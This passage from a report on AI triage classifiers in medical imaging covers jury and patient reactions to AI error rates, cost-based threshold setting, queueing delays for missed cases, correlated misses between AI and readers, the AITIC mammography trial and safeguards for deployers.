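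The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only one false omission rate. A version with a rate of 20% would make them easier to separate. The higher rate should help the radiologist less if jurors excuse the miss because the AI seems reliable, but at least as much if they excuse it because the AI is fallible.

The argument that the bleed must have been hard to see doesn't follow from the figure. Because a false omission rate varies with prevalence, an AI with a rate of 1% may be excellent or useless. With a specificity of 90%, these are the shares of bleeds it would miss:

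| Scans that show a bleed | Bleeds missed by an AI with a 1% false omission rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% |

In the top row, the AI is no better than chance. A juror who hears "1%" and concludes that the AI finds 99% of bleeds has mistaken a share of negative results for a share of bleeds. Even Brown University's article defines the false omission rate as "the proportion of AI results that AI incorrectly flagged as negative", which sounds like a share of all results rather than of negative ones.

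The AI's miss of this particular bleed is better evidence that the bleed was hard to see than the AI's error rate is. Radiologists and software tend to miss the same cancers, as the Mirai data of Bernstein and colleagues showed. But the radiologists still caught 63% of the cancers that the software would have cleared, so a miss by software doesn't show that a careful reader would have missed the same thing. The mock jurors gave the AI's miss little weight and its error rate much more, although the rate is almost no evidence about this patient's scan. A court could learn more by having several radiologists who don't know the outcome read the scan among others.

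Whether a radiologist can reasonably rely on a negative result depends on what the job requires. If the hospital expects a radiologist to read every scan, a low false omission rate is no reason to read some of them carelessly. The team told participants in its next experiment that radiologists owe the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. That standard compares a radiologist with other radiologists, not with the AI. But it could fall if radiologists in general look less closely at scans that software has cleared.

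The 50% false discovery rate is more relevant because it describes the kind of flag the radiologist overruled. Participants who weren't told this rate may have assumed that the AI was nearly always right. But a flag that is right half the time is still a strong warning, and missing a bleed is far worse than taking another look. A radiologist who overrules such a flag ought to need a better reason than one who had no warning. Yet the mock jurors blamed the two about equally (48.8% and 56.3%, not a statistically significant difference), so disclosure may have made them too lenient. In the running example, 92% of flags are false, which would give a radiologist a better defence.

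### Reading the scan twice

In 2026, the same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, with 282 mock jurors. It again used the bleed case. A 50-year-old patient showed signs of a stroke, and the AI correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist reported no bleed, so the treating doctor gave a drug that worsened the bleeding and left the patient with permanent brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

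AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) first reports this result backwards, saying that jurors sided with the patient more often after two readings, and then gives the correct counts. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) wrongly states that the jury found the radiologist had met the standard of care after two readings, when a small majority found the opposite. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* gets the direction right but describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after one reading, while the counts give 41%.

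The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so a second reading seems to remove most of the penalty, even though the patient's bleed was missed either way. Jurors may have taken the first reading as proof that the radiologist had looked at the scan independently. A hospital might have good medical reasons to require an independent first reading, since it could protect against automation bias, but this experiment measured only blame. It also doesn't show whether two readings would protect a radiologist from blame when the AI has missed the bleed too.

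### What the verdicts reward

Radiologists seem to be legally safer when they agree with the AI's flags, as *Explainability matters* (2025) also concludes. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, which found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in medicine.

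That caution exposes patients to unnecessary tests. In the running example, a radiologist who never overruled a flag would send 990 healthy people for further tests to find 90 who had the condition. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both juror experiments, told Penn State that the burden of disagreeing with AI is too high and that patients bear it through anxiety and extra tests. Radiologists already tend to follow false alarms. In the Rhode Island experiment on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the false-positive rate rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. Disclosing the false discovery rate should ease the legal pressure, because a radiologist with good grounds for overruling a flag could show the jury how often flags are wrong.

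If radiologists respond as the students in the drone-photo experiment did, disclosing the false omission rate will lead them to check unflagged scans less. It could also make jurors more forgiving when a radiologist misses something.

Deployers have to weigh the legal protection of a second reading against the time it takes. Bernstein, in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), leaves that choice to each practice. A hospital that pays for second readings only to protect itself in court may be taking readers away from work where they would find more disease.

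#### Does disclosure let developers off?

Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of both juror experiments, told AJMC that software companies usually face little legal risk in these cases in US courts. He suspects they will become better able to protect themselves.

Disclosing a miss rate could help developers shift the blame for a weakness in their software onto people who can't fix it. Suppose a developer has told a hospital that its classifier missed 6 of 20 patients with dense tissue. When another such patient goes undiagnosed, the developer can argue that the hospital and the radiologist knew the risk and accepted it.

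Keeping the miss rate secret would probably leave those people worse off. A patient who sues the developer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. *Explainability matters* warns that this may be so difficult that patients sue the doctor or hospital instead, and hiding the miss rate makes the proof harder still. The radiologist would then face jurors who had heard no error rate. In the bleed case, those jurors were harsher than jurors who had heard one, whether the AI had found the bleed or missed it.

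However, the mock jurors could only judge the radiologist. When fewer of them found a breach, the rest may have blamed the developer, the hospital or nobody. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where such blame goes in four accidents involving generative AI, such as a business losing its data. They asked 199 people in the US to divide the fault between the victim, the company offering the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one accident. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide it again.

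One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, with the AI removed, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That count includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgements (27%), the victim or the user got more than proportional scaling would have given them. The experiment involved neither medicine nor error rates, but it suggests that jurors who blame the software won't necessarily make its developer pay.

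The law can assign blame more firmly. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so patients won't have to prove that the developer was careless. Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. Patients may accept some sharing of blame. In a 2021 survey of women in breast screening, cited in *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about 52% held developers and radiologists jointly responsible for an AI's mistakes.

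A warning should shift responsibility only if the person who receives it can act on it. If a radiologist was warned about dense tissue, a jury could fairly ask whether they looked harder at those scans. But a radiologist can't tell from a false omission rate of 1% for all patients which scans need a closer look, so reporting that rate shouldn't shift any blame from the developer.

### From vignettes to verdicts

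Each mock juror read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear far more detail, including experts from both sides, and argue with one another before they decide. An expert for the patient could explain that an AI with a 1% false omission rate might miss 45% of bleeds, which might remove the radiologist's advantage. Deliberation could also weaken the effect of an error rate, or strengthen it if one confident juror used the figure to persuade the others.

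Both experiments on radiologists were run by the same team, concerned US law, and got their clearest results from the same bleed case. In many other countries, judges decide such cases without a jury. Most US malpractice cases also end in a settlement, as Penn State notes, so error rates may matter mainly by affecting how lawyers expect a jury to decide.

### When patients see the disagreement

Unlike mock jurors, who know that the radiologist was wrong, patients usually learn of a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI before anyone knows which is right. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine the results of a lung-cancer screening scan. In the version that caused trouble, the radiologist reported a low risk of cancer (1% to 2%) and advised another scan in six months, while the AI reported a medium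 risk (5% to 15%) and advised further tests at once.

Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist at 4.01 out of 6, compared with 4.57 when there was no AI. The share who would follow the radiologist's advice fell from 63% to 48%, although the advice was the same. Ratings did not fall measurably when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, and they did not rise when the two agreed. Even people who generally prefer less treatment did not side with the radiologist who advised waiting. Madanay suggests they may have thought the AI was more accurate.

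Hindsight can't explain this result, because nobody knew whether the patient had cancer. Patients and jurors both penalise the radiologist who does less than the AI advises, which gives radiologists reason to order more tests. The experiment gave no accuracy figures for the AI or the radiologist, so it doesn't show whether disclosing them would help. But at a risk of 5% to 15%, at least 85% of such patients don't have cancer, and about half the participants still wanted the tests at once.

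An explanation may help more than a number alone. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 90.5% of surveyed patients wanted doctors to fully explain any disagreement with the AI. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes an experiment with 600 women having routine mammograms in Milan. When a hypothetical report showed that the AI disagreed with the radiologist, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 out of 100, and the share who would consider legal action rose from 38.7% to 60.7%. When a note explained the disagreement, trust largely held up, and fewer women considered suing or seeking a second opinion.

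That is good for radiologists, but not always for patients, because sometimes the AI is right. A woman reassured by the note might not seek the second opinion that would have found her cancer. The note could also include the chance that such a flag is correct, about 1 in 12 in the running example, so that she can decide whether to ask for a second opinion.

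## How should a deployer set the threshold and guard against the remaining misses?

A deployer has to decide in advance how many misses to accept and what else might catch them, whereas jurors and patients judge a miss after it has happened.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The threshold can come from the same comparison of costs that tells an operator when to overrule a negative result. Suppose a case has a probability p of being positive. If the hospital clears it, the expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. If the hospital flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

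p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every patient whose chance of having the condition is above 1%, even though 99 of every 100 patients at that threshold don't have it.

If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 99, the classifier in the running example has a total loss of 1,980 units, with 990 from its ten misses and 990 from its 990 false alarms. Flagging nobody would give a loss of 9,900 units, as would flagging everybody. A lower threshold would reduce the classifier's total loss if each miss it avoided added fewer than 99 false alarms.

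The rule doesn't specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which depends on what happens to a case after the classifier sorts it. In rule-out, a false alarm leads to a reading that finds nothing and sometimes a needless recall, so a missed cancer could be hundreds or thousands of times worse. If a human would otherwise read the scan, only the misses that the reader would have caught count against clearing it, as in the net false omission rate.

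#### When the scores are not probabilities

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that 1% of the cases with a score of 1% are positive. Many classifiers are not calibrated. A classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives scores that fit a population in which half of all patients are sick. In a clinic where only 1% of patients are sick, a patient with a score of 50% has a real risk of about 1%, so flagging every score above 1% would flag far too many people.

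A deployer with past cases and known outcomes can correct this by grouping the cases by score and counting the positives in each group. The Mirai data allow a rough version:

| Mirai score | Mammograms | Cancers | Actual risk | Healthy women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 11,287 | 3 | 0.03% | 3,761 |
| Above 0.02, up to 0.05 | 29,840 | 46 | 0.15% | 648 |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 0.39% | 252 |
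| Above 0.20 | 29,009 | 641 | 2.2% | 44 |

The cost rule clears a group if the deployer considers a miss less bad than the number of false alarms in the last column. A deployer who considers a miss as bad as 99 false alarms would clear the first three groups and set the threshold at 0.20 or a little higher. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the threshold moves to 0.05, and at 1,000 it moves to 0.02. A deployer who treated the scores as probabilities would set the threshold for the 99-to-1 case at 0.01, where Mirai clears nobody.

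As a deployer clears more cases, the share of cancers missed rises faster than the share of reading saved. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019) simulated clearing examinations using a ten-point score. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 saved 17% of the reading and missed 1% of the true-positive examinations. Clearing everything up to 5 saved 47% and missed 7%.

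#### When the reviewers are overloaded

The rule also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but once staff are busy, each extra flag delays every case behind it. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* simulates a clinic whose one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, with a classifier that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. Lowering the threshold saved patients with a blockage more and more time until the classifier was flagging about 20% of the patients without one. Below that threshold, false alarms clogged the priority queue and the time saved shrank. Meanwhile, the extra delay grew from less than 15 minutes to about 50 for patients with a type of brain bleed that the classifier didn't look for.

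If the staff can review only a fixed number of cases, they should review the highest-scoring ones first. Suppose the hospital in the running example has time for 800 of its 1,080 flags. Its real threshold is then the 800th-highest score, and it needs to know the miss rate at that score rather than at the threshold set in the software.

### What a miss costs when a person still reads every scan

In prioritisation, a miss costs time, and queueing theory can estimate how much. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the share of cases that a classifier flags as

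f = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp),

which is 10.8% in the running example. Suppose one reader is busy for a share ρ of the time and needs S minutes per scan on average, whatever the scan shows. Scans arrive at random, reading times vary at random (they follow an exponential distribution), and the reader finishes the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one. The general formulas in *A Quantitative Framework* then reduce to three:

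- wait without a classifier = ρS ÷ (1 − ρ)
- wait of a flagged case = ρS ÷ (1 − fρ)
- wait of an unflagged case = ρS ÷ [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

With ten minutes per scan, they give these average waits:

| Reader busy | No classifier | Flagged | Unflagged, misses included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 min | 5 min | 11 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 9 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 10 min | 100 min |
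| 95% | 190 min | 11 min | 212 min |

At 90%, the classifier shortens the wait for flagged cases by about 89% and lengthens it for unflagged cases by about 11%. A patient whom the classifier misses therefore waits ten minutes longer than she would without it, and 90 minutes longer than if it had flagged her. The average patient with the condition waits 19 minutes instead of 90. If the reader interrupts the current scan whenever a flag arrives, the wait falls to about one minute for flagged cases and rises to about 101 minutes for the others.

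Lowering the threshold reduces the number of misses, but the patients who are still missed wait longer. If the classifier flagged 30% of scans instead of 10.8%, unflagged patients would wait 123 minutes.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, checked a model of this kind against 11,252 chest scans for blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after one US academic hospital began using triage software. During working hours, the mean time to a first report on a scan with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47, a saving of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). The model had predicted 30. On nights and weekends, when scans arrived more slowly, the model predicted a saving of two minutes and the actual saving was three, which could be chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital may have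 contributed to these savings.

Those averages combine the clots that the software flagged with those it missed. But the slowest 2.5% of working-hours reports took more than 425 minutes before the change and more than 199 minutes afterwards, so the patients whose clots it missed don't seem to have been left at the end of the queue.

Missed scans can wait much longer if the software ranks the whole list. The 11% figure assumes that the reader takes unflagged scans in order of arrival. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a university hospital worklist that put X-rays with no apparent abnormality last. According to *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, a review, this cut the reporting time for critical findings from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50. But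 X-rays with missed findings went to the end of the list, where newer arrivals could keep overtaking them. Baltruschat and colleagues describe the resulting delays as dangerously long. A deployer can prevent the worst delays by moving any scan that has waited beyond a set time to the front, whatever its score.

In rule-out, no reader reaches the missed scan, so the formulas don't apply and the delay has no set end. If the software clears a scan that shows cancer, the woman waits until she notices symptoms or until the next screening round, which may be two years away and may use the same software. A patient discharged by software after a single visit may have no next appointment. Because M is much larger in rule-out, the same classifier needs a lower threshold there than in prioritisation.

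### Why the miss rates of two checks do not multiply

Many deployers count on a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose an AI misses 10% of patients with the condition and a reader misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 2%, but that is right only if the reader is as likely to spot one of the AI's misses as any other case. Out of 100 patients with the condition, the reader's 20 misses could fall in several ways:

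| | Reader's misses among the AI's 10 misses | Reader's misses among the 90 the AI finds | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 18 | 2% |
| Reader misses half of what the AI misses | 5 | 15 | 5% |
| Reader misses everything the AI misses | 10 | 10 | 10% |

The figure a deployer needs is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of the AI's own misses that the reader also misses.

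Even a weak correlation between the AI's misses and the reader's can cause a large error in the estimated rate at which both miss a case. A correlation of 0.25 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical) raises that rate from 2% to 5%. In the Mirai data, the correlation was about 0.31, although the radiologists had never seen Mirai's scores.

Showing readers the AI's output adds a further source of overlap. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent less time on examinations the AI had tagged as normal than on others. The researchers regard this as a better use of the radiologists' time, and for most women it is, but every cancer the AI wrongly tags as normal is also in the group that radiologists examine more quickly.

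Dependence also changes where the threshold should be. A hospital that wants a residual miss rate of 2%, and whose readers miss half of what the AI misses, needs an AI that misses 4% of patients, not 10%. It should also check that the share of AI misses that readers also miss stays the same as the threshold falls, because the remaining misses might be the hardest to catch. In the Mirai data this share barely changed, with radiologists missing 37% of the cancers below the 0.20 threshold and 39% of those below 0.05.

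### Clearing mammograms without a reader: the AITIC trial

The Spanish trial that reported more cancers and less work, known as AITIC, is the closest thing to a test of rule-out in a working screening programme. Two radiologists in Córdoba read each of the 31,301 women's mammograms in the usual way. In parallel, the software Transpara scored each one from 1 to 10. The AI strategy classed scores of 1 to 7 as normal unread and sent the rest to two radiologists, who had the software's help. OncoDaily gives the counts, from which the number of recalls follows:

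| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% (about 1,500) | 5.5% (about 1,720) |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with about 40,000 fewer readings, but it also recalled about 190 more women who didn't have cancer.

AuntMinnie and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, write that the recall rate met the trial's non-inferiority criterion, but OncoDaily writes that it failed. OncoDaily's version is more plausible because it also gives the margin as a 5% relative difference, and a 14.8% rise in recalls exceeds that.

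Of the 24 cancers that only ordinary reading found, the software had cleared 11, and radiologists reading with its help had missed the other 13. Eleven cancers among 19,917 cleared examinations is a low rate, about 1 in 1,800, but it is a net false omission rate, so a cleared woman's real risk is higher.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which made up fewer than half of the cleared examinations. That is about 1 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 1 per 5,400 cleared ordinary digital mammograms. Eleven cancers are few, but chance alone would put nine or more of them in the tomosynthesis group only about 2% of the time, and the UCLA study also found a higher miss rate with tomosynthesis. A deployer could reasonably start by using AI to clear only ordinary digital mammograms, or use a lower threshold for tomosynthesis. The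 trial's researchers asked for more work on how AI performs with tomosynthesis.

All the extra cancers came from the examinations that radiologists still read with the software's help. A programme that gave radiologists the same help but let them read everything might have found the 30 extra cancers and some of the 11. Those 11 are roughly the cancers missed in order to save labour, and they don't show up when AITIC is compared only with unaided double reading.

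The trial can't show whether women end up better off. Doctors treated every cancer that either strategy found, so a cancer that only one strategy missed could not surface later as an interval cancer. The two strategies therefore can't be compared on interval cancers. Nobody knows whether the extra detections will lower deaths from breast cancer, which Bahl names as a key open question. The AI strategy found 35% more in-situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones, and some in-situ cancers would never have caused harm.

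### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

AITIC's software passed on everything it scored 8 or more. A more general approach is to automate the cases the AI is sure of, in either direction, and leave the uncertain ones to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested this on fact-checking. Online participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

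They first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for every statement and measured how often people were right at each level. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better simply to follow it. Where the AI was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. The best policy on these figures was to automate outside that range and ask people inside it. A second experiment with new participants tested the prediction:

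| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the AI | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI if confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% | 20 s |

Dividing the cases outperformed both people and AI, and used less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because they learn little from an uncertain answer. People fell short on the confident cases partly because they trusted their own findings too much. They also tried less hard on these cases. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%.

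The advantage may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the first experiment's data and the new model's scores, without running a new test on people.

The idea applies to triage better than the cut-offs do. The experiment treated passing a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad, and about a third of the statements were false. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a case could be cleared only if its risk were below 1%, rather than below 33%, so far fewer cases would qualify. The method also relies on calibrated scores. If a new scanner makes the software confidently wrong, the person who might have noticed is no longer reviewing those cases.

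### Choosing safeguards

Five safeguards deal with different kinds of miss:

| Safeguard | Misses it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Those that score just below the old one | More readings and false alarms |
| Random re-reading of cleared cases | A few of any kind | Readings that nearly all find nothing |
| Reading before seeing the AI | Those a reader can see but might dismiss after a negative result | Reading time |
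| A route for patients to return | Those that cause symptoms | Extra appointments |
| A limit at which use stops | Future ones, after the classifier gets worse | Staff to take over |

In the Mirai data, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 would give radiologists another 44,093 mammograms to read, in which they would catch 111 cancers, or one for every 397 readings. Re-reading a random sample of everything below 0.20 would catch one for every 604. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 therefore finds more cancers per reading than random sampling, but below 0.05, catching one more cancer takes about 1,370 readings.

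Re-reading a random sample of cases is useful mainly for measuring the miss rate, because the sample can include cases that the classifier gets confidently wrong, which can't be identified from its scores. A deployer should keep the sample small enough to sustain the re-reading but large enough to give a meaningful estimate.

Having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result guards against automation bias, but not against cancers that are hard for both to detect. It doesn't help in rule-out, where nobody reads the scan. In his interview with AJMC, Bernstein mentions this approach as one possible solution but says research still has to establish which ways of working improve diagnosis. Radiologists also lose the time they would save on scans the AI tags as normal. A hospital that adopts this approach should decide what happens when the radiologist has marked a finding and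 the AI has not. If radiologists can withdraw the finding without giving a reason, the AI's negative result can still lead them to dismiss a cancer they had caught. One sensible rule would let radiologists add findings based on the AI's output but require a second person to agree before anyone removes one.

A route back is the only one of the five safeguards that can catch a miss that no reader could have seen on the image. It depends on patients knowing that a negative result isn't conclusive. A person should assess the returning patient, because the classifier that missed her once may well miss her again. The hospital should also record her return as a possible miss, since in rule-out these patients may be the earliest sign that something is wrong. Patients with silent conditions, such as an aneurysm that has not burst, will have no symptoms to prompt a return.

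A stopping limit works only if the deployer sets it before the results come in, because otherwise the deployer can explain away each bad month. It also reacts slowly. Suppose the hospital in the running example re-reads 1,000 cleared scans, finds every miss among them, and stops using the classifier if there are four or more. The hospital would have about a 3% chance of stopping a classifier that still worked as intended, and only about a 43% chance of stopping one whose false-negative rate had tripled to 30%. Misses discovered when patients return or when other hospitals report cancers should also count towards the limit.

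To stop using its software, a programme also needs enough radiologists to take over the readings. If a programme running the AITIC strategy switched its software off, its radiologists would have 2.7 times as many readings to do. A programme that had already cut its staff to match the lower workload could not stop, even if it reached its limit. It could instead prepare a smaller step, such as having one radiologist read each mammogram that the software would have cleared. In AITIC, this would have added 19,917 readings, half as many as a return to full double reading would have added.
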